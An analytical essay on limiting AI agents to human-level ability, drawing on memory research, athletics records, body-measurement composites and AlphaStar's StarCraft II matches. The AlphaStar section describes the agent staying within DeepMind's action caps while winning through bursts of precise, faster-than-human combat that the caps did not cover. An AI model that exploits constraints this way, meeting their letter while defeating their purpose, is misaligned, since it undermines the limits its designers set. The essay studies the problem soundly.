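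The study found that such people are not also exceptional at recognising faces. The man with the record for names and faces credits his performance entirely to mnemonic techniques and training, which may be why it doesn't carry over. *Neural Evidence of Superior Memory* recounts a training experiment from the late 1970s with two college students who could initially repeat about seven digits, which is ordinary. After several hundred hours of practice, both could recall more than 80. They began by rehearsing the digits, and improved greatly once they started encoding them in groups of three or four. Someone who trains this long on digits has less time to train other abilities, such as reaction speed.

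Memory champions tend to be above average in other abilities too, though. *Hippocampal–caudate nucleus interactions support exceptional memory performance* studied 23 of the world's top 50 memory athletes. Their general intellectual level was so high that the researchers looked for comparable controls through Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, and foundations for gifted students. This fits the positive manifold, although intelligent people may also be more inclined to take up the sport.

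The pattern is different for people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can recall what happened on most days of their lives. According to the review *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, their intelligence is generally in the normal range. Of five studies that tested how many digits they could repeat, three found average results and two found that they did better than the comparison group. An agent with their recall of past events and a memory champion's capacity for digits would combine two human records that seem largely unrelated.

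### The speed-accuracy trade-off

Even when all the levels in a composite profile come from one person, that person may be unable to reach them all at once. One reason is the speed-accuracy trade-off, in which people can usually respond faster by accepting more errors, or make fewer errors by taking longer. This is separate from the rarity of all-round talent, which concerns how levels vary between people.

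Two qualities can trade off within each person and still correlate positively across people. *Validating an Online Portuguese Battery to Measure Working Memory Capacity* reports that people who did better on the processing part of a task also did better on its memory part. Similarly, a talented person can be faster and more accurate than most others and still lose accuracy by hurrying.

*Speed versus accuracy instructions in the response time concealed information test* explains the trade-off between speed and accuracy as a movable threshold. A person collects evidence until it favours one option strongly enough to reach the threshold, then responds. Raising the threshold makes decisions slower but better informed.

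*Pupillometric investigation into the speed‐accuracy trade‐off in a visuo‐motor aiming task* shows the trade-off in seventeen people who tried to hit targets within 750 milliseconds. In different blocks, they were told to be fast, to be accurate or to balance the two. Overall, they hit 86% of the targets in time. They responded faster when told to be fast than when told to be accurate (p = 0.006), but were less accurate. The instructions clearly affected accuracy (p < 0.001). Within each person's trials, slower responses were only slightly more accurate (average correlation 0.07), so most of the trial-to-trial variation in accuracy had other causes.

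Laboratories often measure a person's best speed and best accuracy separately. In *The Impact of Speed-Accuracy Instructions on Spatial Congruency Effects*, participants attended two sessions about six days apart, responding as quickly as possible in one and as accurately as possible in the other. The three best performers under each instruction could win 10 euros. A designer who set an agent's speed limit from a participant's fast session and its accuracy limit from her accurate session would be combining two limits that she did not reach in the same session.

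The threshold model shows how far beyond her an agent at both caps would be. In its standard form, evidence for the correct answer grows at an average rate v, with random noise that has a variance of 1 per second. The person responds when the evidence reaches a for the correct option or −a for the wrong one. Then

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) · tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. Suppose that v is 2, an invented value. With a threshold of 0.3, she decides in 81 milliseconds on average and is right 77% of the time. With a threshold of 0.8, she takes 369 milliseconds and is right 96% of the time. The composite is 96% accuracy in 81 milliseconds, and no threshold gives her that. She would need a v of about 4.3, which means collecting evidence more than twice as fast as she does.

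Batteries like the NIH Toolbox can't show how often particular combinations of speed and accuracy occur, because some of their scores merge the two. In the computerised card-sorting task that Bardach and colleagues analysed, children who got up to 80% correct were scored on accuracy alone. Those above 80% also earned points for speed, so two children could get the same score with quite different combinations of speed and accuracy.

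A cap on an agent's fastest reaction also doesn't account for how often people are slow. When researchers sort each person's trials from fastest to slowest, speed usually correlates more strongly with intelligence in the slower trials, according to Sorjonen and colleagues. People with low intelligence scores are sometimes very fast, but they are more likely to have an occasional extremely slow response. An agent that always reacts at the capped speed has no such lapses. A 30-minute battery also doesn't measure endurance, such as how many more lapses people have after eight hours of work.

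## Sporting records and body measurements: composites that fit no person

Athletics offers a direct test of the absence claim, because the record in each event and the name of its holder are public. In *World-record envelopes*, Yinger (2026) collected the men's and women's records in 13 running events, from the 100 metres to the marathon, as they stood in November 2024. He added the 2020 records for six distances each in freestyle swimming and speed skating, and looked for a formula relating record speed to distance.

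In Yinger's analysis, each curve gives one athlete's best speed at every distance. The upper envelope of these curves follows whichever curve is highest at each point, so it gives the world-record speed at each distance. This envelope is a composite profile in which each distance is a dimension.

Yinger compared seven formulas for the envelope. The best fit was

S = a + b · ln((1 + √(1 + D²)) / D)

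where S is speed in miles per hour and D is distance in miles. For men's running, a is 13.49, b is 3.14, and the formula accounts for about 99% of the variance in record speeds. The curve drops steeply over the sprints and then flattens out. Between 1900 and 2020 it moved up by nearly 3 mph, with no detectable change in shape.

Yinger also fitted curves to the personal bests of five male record holders. Unlike the envelope, each curve is close to a straight line over the distances the man races. The line is steep for the sprinter Usain Bolt and nearly flat for Joshua Cheptegei, who holds the records for 5,000 and 10,000 metres.

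A record curve can bend even when every runner's speed falls in a straight line with distance. As a simplified example, suppose that each runner has a number q, and that runner q's speed over distance D is 2q − q²D, in arbitrary units. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero shows that the fastest runner at distance D has q = 1/D and runs at speed 1/D. The record curve, which is the envelope of the runners' lines, is therefore the curve 1/D. The runner with q = 1 holds the record at D = 1, with a speed of 1. At D = 1.5 his speed is only 0.5, while the record is 0.67.

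The fitted curves of real runners also fall below record speed outside their best events. Bolt's curve gives about 19.7 mph at 400 metres, where the record is 20.8. The curve of Hicham El Guerrouj, who holds the 1,500-metre record, gives about 14.5 mph at 5,000 metres, where the record is 14.8.

Nine men held the 13 records in Yinger's data. Four of them held two each, always at neighbouring distances, such as 100 and 200 metres. El Guerrouj held both the 1,500 metres and mile records until July 2026, when Josh Kerr took the mile record, according to *Ratified*, a notice from World Athletics, the sport's governing body. Kerr passed 1,500 metres in 3:27.62, 1.62 seconds slower than El Guerrouj's record for that distance, so different men now hold records at distances only 109 metres apart.

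### Mistaking the envelope for a runner

Many researchers explain the shape of the record curve by human physiology. Yinger quotes Roy and colleagues, who attribute the extra speed over short distances to anaerobic metabolism, which releases energy without oxygen, and the gradual decline in speed over long distances to aerobic metabolism, which uses oxygen. On this view, the bend in the curve marks the distance at which a runner's body switches from anaerobic to aerobic metabolism.

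Yinger objects that no runner follows the curve. Its slope shows the drop in winning speed from one record holder to a different one in a longer race. He accepts that each runner may shift gradually from anaerobic to aerobic metabolism, but the record curve can't show where, because the shift differs between runners. He also criticises studies that build a detailed model of one runner's physiology and then use average values for a group of world-record holders as its inputs.

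A designer would make the same mistake by giving a simulated runner the record speed at every distance and calling the result a model of human speed and endurance. That runner would cover 100 metres in 9.58 seconds and also run a marathon in 1:59:30, the time World Athletics lists for Sabastian Sawe's April 2026 record.

Yinger's evidence that individual curves are straight is fairly thin. He fitted three coefficients to between five and nine personal bests per runner, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a narrow range of distances. He acknowledges that the curves fail outside that range. Bolt's, extended to 800 metres, gives him a walking pace of about 3 mph. But the objection to reading the envelope as one body only requires that runners differ in how quickly they slow down, which the list of record holders shows, so it holds even if the individual curves aren't straight.

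### All ten world records in one decathlon

Speeds at different distances are hard to combine into one result, but the decathlon has an official method for combining events. A decathlete competes in ten events over two days and earns points in each, and the highest total wins. The formula for runs is

points = A · (B − T)^C

where T is the time in seconds. For jumps and throws it is

points = A · (M − B)^C

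where M is the result, in centimetres for jumps and metres for throws. Each event has its own constants A, B and C, and the points are rounded down to a whole number. Gassmann, Fröhlich and Emrich (2016), in *Structural Analysis of Women’s Heptathlon*, describe the same type of formula for the heptathlon, the women's event with seven disciplines. For the men's 100 metres, A is 25.4347, B is 18 and C is 1.81. Bolt's 9.58 seconds is therefore worth 25.4347 × 8.42^1.81, or 1,202 points.

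Kevin Mayer of France set the decathlon world record of 9,126 points at Talence in September 2018 (Gault 2018, *Kevin Mayer (9126 Points) Breaks Ashton Eaton’s World Record in the Decathlon*). Rhein-Zeitung's *Ex-Zehnkämpfer Hingsen* (2026) still gave it as the record in June 2026. World Athletics ratified two of the single-event records in 2026, Armand Duplantis's pole vault of 6.31 metres in July and Ja'Kobe Tharp's 12.75 seconds in the 110-metre hurdles in September. The table applies the formula to all ten world records and to Mayer's results.

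| Event | World record | Points | Mayer, 2018 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 9.58 s | 1,202 | 10.55 s | 963 |
| Long jump | 8.95 m | 1,312 | 7.80 m | 1,010 |
| Shot put | 23.56 m | 1,323 | 16.00 m | 851 |
| High jump | 2.45 m | 1,244 | 2.05 m | 850 |
| 400 m | 43.03 s | 1,164 | 48.42 s | 889 |
| 110 m hurdles | 12.75 s | 1,142 | 13.75 s | 1,007 |
| Discus | 75.56 m | 1,416 | 50.54 m | 882 |
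| Pole vault | 6.31 m | 1,335 | 5.45 m | 1,051 |
| Javelin | 98.48 m | 1,331 | 71.90 m | 918 |
| 1,500 m | 3:26.00 | 1,218 | 4:36.11 | 705 |
| Total | | 12,687 | | 9,126 |

An athlete who matched the world records in all ten decathlon events would score 12,687 points, 39% more than the best decathlete in history. That is an average of 1,269 points per event, more than any decathlete has scored in any one event. The highest single-event score is 1,194, for Simon Ehammer's 8.51 m long jump, according to blue News' *Simon Ehammer with Swiss long jump record of 8.51 m* (2026). Halfway through that competition, Ehammer was on course for a total of a little over 8,700 points, well short of Mayer's record.

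Some of the gap arises because specialists set their records fresh, while a decathlete throws the javelin after eight other events. Tiredness probably isn't the main cause, though, because Mayer set personal bests during his record decathlon. Scroll.in (2018) lists two on the first day, in the 100 metres and the long jump, and Business Standard's *French decathlete Mayer smashes world record* reports another in the javelin. His 1,500 metres time is weaker evidence of his limits, since he needed only 4:49 to break the record.

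The 39% also depends on the scoring. Because C is greater than 1 in every event, each centimetre or hundredth of a second of improvement earns slightly more points than the one before, which favours extreme results. Different constants would change the percentage, but the composite athlete would still win because it beats Mayer in all ten events.

A more serious reservation is that the best sprinters and throwers mostly never try the decathlon. Battles, Noble and Chapman (2025) note in *Predicting high‐performance decathlon career best* that coaches commonly steer athletes towards it when they are moderately good at many events but unlikely to reach national or international level in any one. Mayer's total is the highest among people who entered, and somebody who chose another sport might have beaten it. But it's very unlikely that anyone would have come close to 12,687, which would take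 an average of 1,269 points in events that reward quite different bodies and skills.

Training widens the difference between specialists and all-rounders. Battles and colleagues point out that a coach has to divide training time among ten events whose technical and physical demands don't always complement one another. Edouard (2025), in *Performance and Health in Combined Events*, cites Kunz and Kaufmann, who found that national-level decathletes and world-class specialists move differently when sprinting and throwing the javelin. An agent that learns ten skills separately can avoid this competition for training time.

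### Why correlations change among the elite

How often one athlete excels at several events depends on how strongly results in those events correlate, and the correlations differ between samples. In *The Influence of the ACTN3 R577X Genotype on Performance*, de Assis Nunes, Ceylan and colleagues (2025) calculated correlations for 31 Brazilian decathletes aged 18 to 50 while looking for effects of a gene involved in fast muscle contraction. The athletes had competed at levels from national championships to the Olympics. Gassmann and colleagues used a more select sample, the 200 results of the top ten heptathletes at each of 13 World Championships and seven Olympic Games.

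| Pair of events | Brazilian decathletes | Top-ten heptathletes |
|---|---|---|
| Hurdles and long jump | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| High jump and long jump | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Sprint and long jump | 0.73 (100 m) | 0.48 (200 m) |
| Javelin and longest run | not significant (1,500 m) | −0.35 (800 m) |

The samples differ in sex, events and size, so the table isn't a clean comparison. But the differences for high jump and long jump, and for hurdles and long jump, are too large for chance alone to explain, and they are in the direction selection would produce.

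In a mixed sample, some athletes are younger, fitter, better coached or more experienced than others, and these advantages help in almost every event. They correspond to the common factor U in the normal model. Nearly all Olympic finalists are fit, experienced and well coached, so U varies little among them, and the correlations mostly reflect other differences, such as whether an athlete's build suits throwing or running.

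Choosing athletes by their total score can push the correlations between events below zero. If two decathletes both score 8,000 points and one has 100 more in the shot put, that athlete must have 100 fewer across the other events. For k equally variable events with the same correlation r between every pair, the variance of the total is proportional to k + k(k − 1)r. If every athlete has the same total, this variance is zero, so r must be −1/(k − 1). That is −0.11 for ten events and −0.17 for seven, even if being good at one event does nothing to hinder another.

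Van Damme and colleagues reported this kind of reversal among 600 world-class decathletes in *Performance constraints in decathletes*, published in *Nature* in 2002. Across the whole group, athletes who did well in one event tended to do well in others, but trade-offs appeared among athletes of similar overall standard. In particular, those who did well in events that need explosive power, such as the 100 metres and shot put, tended to do worse in the 1,500 metres. Some negative correlations would appear in such a comparison anyway, because athletes with similar totals who score higher in one event generally score lower elsewhere. The pattern of which events conflict is therefore better evidence of a physical trade-off than the existence of a negative correlation alone.

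The heptathlon result needs the same caution. Gassmann and colleagues associate the sprints, jumps and throws with fast-twitch muscle fibres, which contract quickly and powerfully, and the 800 metres with slow-twitch fibres, which support endurance, so a conflict between javelin and 800 metres is plausible. But selection could account for part of the −0.35, and the 200 results come from far fewer than 200 women because many competed several times.

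Balanced athletes didn't do best in these competitions either. Gassmann and colleagues sorted the heptathletes into generalists and specialists by the pattern of their points, and the specialists averaged 6,518 points to the generalists' 6,349. According to a principle the paper quotes, the scoring tables were supposed to keep a specialist from making up for weak events and beating a more versatile athlete.

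A negative correlation among elite athletes doesn't justify putting a negative r into the population formulas. The number of people who are extreme on everything depends on the correlation in the whole population, which can be positive even when selecting on the total makes it negative among the people selected. The elite figures do show that an agent's designer can't assume champions are good at everything, since someone who reaches the top on a total usually has an uneven profile.

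### Pilots who were average on everything

Equipment designers faced the conjunction problem decades before designers of artificial agents, with average measurements as well as extreme ones. In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), Gilbert Daniels of the US Air Force used body measurements of 4,063 flying personnel to see how many were average on ten dimensions that mattered for clothing. He counted a man as average on a dimension if his measurement was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a range that includes roughly a quarter of people.

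Daniels applied the measurements one after another. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height. Only 302 of those also had an average chest circumference, and 143 of the 302, fewer than 4% of all the men, had an average sleeve length as well. Two men were left after nine measurements, and neither was average on the tenth.

Because body measurements are correlated, 143 men were average on the first three, compared with the roughly 72 expected if the measurements had been independent and about 26% of men had been average on each. But correlation helps much less when a man must fall within a narrow band around the mean on all ten dimensions. Under the normal model with one common factor, the expected number of men out of 4,063 who are average on all ten is about 0.002 if the measurements are independent and about 0.04 if every pair has a correlation of 0.6, so Daniels's count of zero is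 the expected result in either case.

This matters for proposals to limit an agent to average human ability, such as Trazzi and Yampolskiy's. If the designer sets each limit at the average separately, the agent's profile probably matches nobody's, because people usually have strengths and weaknesses. But the agent isn't superhuman. Its total is also average, so about half of all people equal or beat it on any task where performance depends on the sum of the ability levels.

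Daniels concluded that the average man was a misleading basis for design. A cockpit built to average dimensions would fit hardly any pilot properly. The alternative was adjustable equipment, with seats and pedals that move and straps that lengthen, to fit men of different sizes.

### Why percentiles of body parts don't add up

To cover a range of bodies, designers commonly built a small figure from the 5th percentile of each body part and a large one from the 95th. Robinette and McConville (1981), in *An Alternative to Percentile Models*, showed that this fails because percentiles other than the 50th don't add up across body parts. Percentiles are useful for the extremes of a single measurement, but a body assembled from 95th-percentile parts is taller than a person at the 95th percentile for height.

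The total-score formula shows how large the error can be. Suppose height is the sum of five segments, such as the lower leg and the trunk, that vary equally and have pairwise correlations of 0.3. The 95th percentile for each segment is 1.645 standard deviations above average. Stacking five segments of that length gives a height 2.48 standard deviations above average, which only about one person in 150 reaches. If height has a standard deviation of 7 cm, this composite is about 6 cm taller than a real person at the 95th percentile for height. A composite of 5th-percentile segments is too short by the same amount.

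The two errors could lead a designer to provide too much room in some places and the wrong shape in others. A seat and pedals that fit both figures would cover a wider range of heights than intended. Yet the figures would represent only people whose body parts are all large or all small, which leaves out a pilot with long legs and a short trunk.

Robinette and McConville proposed using regression equations instead. The designer chooses a value for the whole body, such as the 95th percentile for height, and predicts each part from it. In the five-segment example, the segments of a person at the 95th percentile for height are on average 1.09 standard deviations above the mean, or at about the 86th percentile. The predicted segments add up to the chosen height because, among people of a given height, the average segment lengths must sum to that height.

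The regression figure describes only the average body at each height. Two pilots of the same height can differ by several centimetres in leg length, so a cockpit that fits the predicted legs may fit neither of them. To fit both, designers need to test the cockpit against several body models with combinations of measurements found in real people.

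## StarCraft II: an agent slower than its opponent on average and at its peak

In December 2018 an AI agent called AlphaStar beat two professional players at the video game *StarCraft II*. DeepMind, the Google laboratory that built it, had capped its speed at levels taken from human play. In at least one game the agent was slower than its opponent both on average and at its fastest, yet many players who watched were sure it had won by being faster than any human. The game's replay files, which record every command from both sides, show how AlphaStar could be slower by both measures and still win by being faster than any human.

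### The game and the speed limits

Players of *StarCraft II* act simultaneously rather than in turns. Each starts with a base and a dozen workers, who collect resources to pay for more workers, buildings, research and an army. A player with no buildings left loses. The map is much larger than the screen, so players move a camera around it. They see enemy units only when their own units or buildings are close enough. Before the game, each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. Professionals usually specialise in one race.

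Players distinguish macro, which is running the economy and planning ahead, from micro, which is controlling individual units in a fight. With good micro, a smaller army can beat a larger one. The player makes all the units shoot at one weak enemy until it dies, pulls damaged units out of range and uses special abilities at the right instant. This takes many separate commands, so the usual measure of a player's speed is actions per minute (APM). *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that a very fast human can average well over 300 APM for several minutes, with five-second bursts above 600.

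Choi (2020), one of AlphaStar's designers, argues in the master's thesis *AlphaStar* that an agent's speed matters for research because changing how a player interacts with a game distorts the game itself. Chess with a microsecond per move would test how efficiently a program runs and leave almost no time to plan. Without a clock, chess would be a much simpler problem of brute-force search. Choi also notes that earlier researchers mostly compared reaction times, or described their agents' interfaces with little explanation.

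For the December matches, DeepMind set four caps, each for a different length of time.

| Period | Maximum APM | Maximum number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

The software ignored any action above these limits. DeepMind based the limits on statistics from human players, but the agent could still choose when to act. It could make 50 actions in one second and then wait for four, or play at 600 APM for half of every minute by alternating five seconds of action with five seconds of rest.

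### Ten wins in ten games

AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from records of their games, then improved by playing against other versions of itself. It received a list of the visible units with their positions and health instead of viewing a screen. The list covered everything its units could see anywhere on the map, so it needed no camera. It gave commands by specifying units and map coordinates, without a mouse or keyboard.

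On 12 December 2018 AlphaStar won all five games against Dario Wünsch (TLO), a Zerg specialist who played as Protoss, the only race DeepMind had trained its agents to use. A week later it won all five games against Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), a Protoss specialist. DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaStar* (2019), describes him as one of the ten strongest Protoss players.

Across these matches AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, MaNa 390 and TLO 678. DeepMind later explained that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire keys. AlphaStar also took 350 milliseconds on average to act on what it observed. DeepMind concluded that the agent had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions. But five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

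Critics thought those bursts had decided the games. *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a discussion on LessWrong, summarises an analysis by Aleksi Pietikäinen, who reported that AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time. This is compatible with the 600 APM cap, because the cap applied to the agent's own actions, and the game's counter records some of those more than once. APM figures are therefore comparable only if both sides' actions are counted in the same way.

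### What the replays show

Korzekwa did this for AI Impacts, a group that studies the progress of AI. Judging only by average and peak APM, MaNa, the human player, was faster than AlphaStar in their second game. He averaged 270 APM to AlphaStar's 180, and his fastest five seconds were at 615 APM to AlphaStar's 495.

Korzekwa then listed the commands behind each peak. MaNa's came early in the game, when he was switching rapidly between his workers and the building that produces them, mostly without giving them new orders. Korzekwa couldn't tell whether MaNa was warming up his fingers, watching two things at once or passing the time, but the switching probably made little difference to the game.

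AlphaStar's speed peaked near the end, in the battle that probably won it the game. It moved its units into MaNa's base while keeping them close together, concentrated its fire on the most vulnerable defenders, and used an ability that lifts enemy units off the ground and disables them. After defeating most of MaNa's army, it sent units to attack his workers. During the fight, it also gave a few orders at its own base to keep production going.

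Human peaks often include actions that take little effort. Korzekwa examined ten seconds of play in which Joona Sotala, a top player known as Serral, made 100 actions, a rate of 600 APM. About a third of them came from repeating the same command to turn larvae into soldiers, which a player can do by holding down a key. Korzekwa also added useless clicks to his own play against the game's built-in opponent. His average rose from 50 to 130 APM, and he did about as well as before.

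To find out how fast people play during combat, he asked *StarCraft* players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals and collected 51 tournament replays. He left out files that were too old to open and match-ups he already had, and stopped when he thought he had enough data, which left 15 games. A replay program gave him each player's APM in five-second intervals. He noted the three highest peaks, watched the replay to check whether the player was mainly fighting, and added two to four intervals of combat per player. He applied a similar procedure to AlphaStar's five games against MaNa.

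| Five-second peaks | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals outside combat, frequent peaks | about 550–600 |
| Professionals in combat, most peaks | about 200–350 |
| Lowest combat peak of a winning professional | 215 |
| AlphaStar's combat peak in its slowest win over MaNa | just under 500 |

Human players peaked above 350 APM in combat a few times, but they were also training units or clicking repeatedly on the same spot. Korzekwa was not confident that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM on combat alone. AlphaStar averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and over 500 for more than five seconds on six. It did so without misplaced clicks, repeated clicks or switching between groups.

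AI Impacts published his list of possible problems with these figures. He is not an expert player, and he decided by eye what counted as combat. The replay program seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which matters when the intervals are only five seconds long. The choice of five seconds was also somewhat arbitrary. The program left out some actions, including camera movements, and he hadn't checked its code for other omissions. Relying on suggestions from Reddit could have biased the choice of players.

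Some of these problems probably make the human figures too high. He was looking for fast players, and the economic commands mixed into their fights inflated their combat APM. Timing errors could affect the comparison in either direction. With only 15 games, he could also have missed a rare fight in which someone matched AlphaStar, so his data are better evidence of what professionals usually do than of what is humanly possible.

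### The combination that no cap covered

AlphaStar's speed, precision and timing each look human when taken separately. At 495 APM, it gave about 41 commands in five seconds, while MaNa gave about 51 in his fastest five seconds. AlphaStar's commands hit their targets exactly, but a professional who takes a moment to aim can also hit the right unit. The agent played fastest in the decisive battle, when any player would want to be fastest.

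As far as Korzekwa's sample shows, people don't achieve all three together. A typical professional peaks at 17 to 29 commands in five seconds of fighting. People aim less accurately when they click faster (the speed-accuracy trade-off), and they have to drag a mouse from one target to the next. AlphaStar specified the target directly, so commanding a different unit was no harder than repeating the last command. It could give 41 precise commands in the time a professional would give at most about 29, some of them imprecise.

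The caps couldn't prevent this because they counted actions regardless of what they did. Switching pointlessly between two groups counted as much as rescuing a damaged unit. DeepMind based the caps on human play, in which a large share of the actions were pointless, but let the agent use its whole allowance on useful ones. Korzekwa observed that AlphaStar seemed to save much of its allowance for moments when it could destroy enemy forces. This was an effective way to win, which is what its training rewarded.

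A separate cap on precision probably wouldn't have solved the problem either. If DeepMind had capped precision at the best human's level, the agent could still have aimed almost perfectly, since people can aim that well when they have time. A limit that made accuracy fall as speed rose would have addressed the combination of speed and precision.

The fights also spread over more of the map than a person could manage. AlphaStar often used Stalkers, units that can learn to teleport a short distance, so a skilled player can move damaged ones out of danger. One participant in *Did AlphaStar just click faster* objected that AlphaStar controlled its units perfectly on what amounted to three screens at once. A human would have had to move the camera between them. Camera movements don't count towards APM, so the published averages left out work that only the human had to do.

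### Other explanations for the wins

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to substantially influence the match, and that AlphaStar probably won because of it. But he thought it was harder to tell whether speed decided the match than many critics did, because AlphaStar had other advantages. Seeing the whole map probably helped it a great deal. MaNa and TLO also faced a different agent in every game, so they couldn't learn one opponent's habits and exploit them in the next game.

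DeepMind tested the camera explanation by training a version that had to move a camera as people do. On DeepMind's internal scale, this version was almost as strong as one trained at the same time without a camera. But MaNa beat a prototype of the camera version in a live game on 24 January 2019, using repeated harassment that it failed to handle. The prototype had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten him. AI Impacts reports that agents with seven days of training lost 94% of their games against the stronger ones. The live game is therefore weak evidence of how much the camera mattered.

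The camera test compared agents with and without a camera, and DeepMind reported no change to their speed limits. The test therefore doesn't support DeepMind's other conclusion from it, that click rate hadn't decided the matches. Testing the effect of speed would require a slower agent with otherwise similar abilities to play the same professionals.

Earlier programs provide better evidence that strategy mattered. Some issued tens of thousands of actions per minute (APM) and still didn't come close to beating professionals, so speed alone isn't enough to win. One participant in the LessWrong discussion added that AlphaStar used about the same APM as its opponent in most fights but clicked better. TLO said AlphaStar had shown him strategies he had never considered. But a particular strategy can still depend on speed to work. Young, in *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, relays Pietikäinen's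 argument that AlphaStar would attack uphill through a narrow passage with a badly chosen army and win anyway because of its bursts of speed.

TLO later advised DeepMind on stricter limits, and his account of their effect supports the critics. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, he described the play before the limits as "a little bit degenerate". The agents often favoured a single type of unit and ended the game with one perfectly executed attack. Soon after DeepMind restricted their APM, he saw more varied strategies.

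Some players saw nothing wrong with winning through better execution. In *StarCraft II DeepMind demonstration Jan 24*, a thread on the forum TL.net, one of them complained that people admire a Korean professional's better control of his soldiers but dismiss the same control in an AI as stupid play at high APM. Another replied that the value of each unit depends on what a player can do with it, so an agent with different abilities is playing almost a different game. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* pointed out that a skilled player who faces a beginner doesn't have to show long-term planning either.

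This is a reasonable defence of the agent, which had been trained to win and broke no rule, but not of the caps. DeepMind had presented them as keeping AlphaStar's speed comparable to a person's, but they did not limit the agent to human ability if it could stay within them and still win through execution no person can match.

### The 2019 version

DeepMind then tightened the limits with advice from professional players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that had to view the game through an in-game camera and could make at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. It acted about 110 milliseconds after observing the game. It also decided in advance when to look again, waiting 370 milliseconds on average and sometimes several seconds, so it could be late to notice something unexpected.

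The new limit is hard to convert into APM. According to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019), one agent action can include selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game may count as three actions. Twenty-two such actions in five seconds could appear as 792 APM. Camera movements also counted toward the agent's limit, although the game doesn't include them in any player's APM.

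The agent played on Battle.net, the game's official server, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment but didn't know which opponent was the AI. Vinyals and colleagues rated it above 99.8% of ranked players, and on average in the top 0.15%. The European server had about 90,000 ranked players, so roughly 135 would be above it.

Its rating was 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. To check their method, Vinyals and colleagues also calculated a rating for TLO from his 200 most recent matches, and got 6,334. In their model, the chance that a player with rating r₁ beats one with rating r₂ is

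P = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / 568)

where Φ is again the share of a standard normal population below a given value. This gives the Protoss agent about a 46% chance of winning a game against TLO, whom the earlier version had beaten five times out of five. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because TLO had played those five games with a race he didn't specialise in, and the new agent also had a camera and played on several maps.

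The published comparison gives action rates for the agent and for humans on Battle.net. It includes both APM and effective APM, which excludes actions the game classifies as redundant. The fourth column is average effective APM divided by average APM.

| Race and player | Average APM | Average effective APM | Effective share | Effective APM, 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran, AlphaStar | 200 | 183 | 92% | 487 |
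| Terran, humans | 260 | 174 | 67% | 671 |
| Protoss, AlphaStar | 205 | 187 | 91% | 503 |
| Protoss, humans | 234 | 165 | 71% | 739 |
| Zerg, AlphaStar | 259 | 211 | 81% | 655 |
| Zerg, humans | 317 | 205 | 65% | 1,259 |

With every race, the agent took fewer actions than the humans but slightly more that were effective, because it wasted fewer. Its peaks were well below theirs even when only effective actions are counted. But these figures don't separate combat from the rest of the game, a distinction that changed the comparison in Korzekwa's analysis. A human peak of 1,259 with Zerg may consist largely of orders to produce soldiers. Korzekwa also looked at some replays that players believed were games against the anonymous agent, though less thoroughly than at the December ones. The highest peaks he saw were about 380 APM and occurred outside combat, which suggests that the new limit did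 remove the inhuman bursts.

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different action limits, in a simplified set-up with one map and one race, and rated them in games against other agents.

| Action limit, compared with the published one | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit barely weakened the agent, so at this level its strength doesn't seem to depend much on extra speed. Raising the limit made the agent weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that it may then have spent more of its training refining micro and less learning varied strategies, which fits what TLO said about play before the restrictions. But these results come from games between agents, and a burst of speed that another agent can answer might still decide a game against a person.

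TLO, one of the paper's authors, judged that the new version had excellent and precise control but didn't feel superhuman. It no longer noticed everything when he attacked in several places at once. MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses. Some differences from human play remained. In *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races*, another TL.net thread, a player asked DeepMind to make future versions select several units by dragging a box around them, as people have to. The same player estimated that the best humans miss about a quarter of the enemy transports that appear on the small overview map, and asked whether the agent did too.

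Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could select groups of units more flexibly than people can, and could aim more accurately than people at places outside the camera view. It also received information that people have to remember or work out, such as how soon an enemy unit could fire again. None of the limits on speed, delay or vision covered these abilities. The agent didn't seem to exploit its extra freedom in selecting and aiming. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to its training, which started from a model that imitated human play and penalised the agent throughout for departing from that model's choices.

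## Experiments that slow agents down or spoil their aim

Replays can't separate AlphaStar's speed from its other advantages, but an experiment can come closer. Researchers limit an agent to human level on one dimension, leave everything else unchanged, and count how many games it still wins.

### Capture the Flag

DeepMind ran experiments of this kind on Capture the Flag, a team game played in a modified version of the first-person shooter *Quake III Arena*. A player scores by taking the flag from the other team's base and carrying it home while their own flag is there. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and returns to base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

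Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents by having them play with and against one another. Each played about 450,000 games, equivalent to more than four years of continuous play. The agents saw only their own first-person view, at low resolution and 15 times a second, and acted through a simulated gamepad. Unlike AlphaStar, they received no list of units and positions. Human players had a sharper picture and finer controls.

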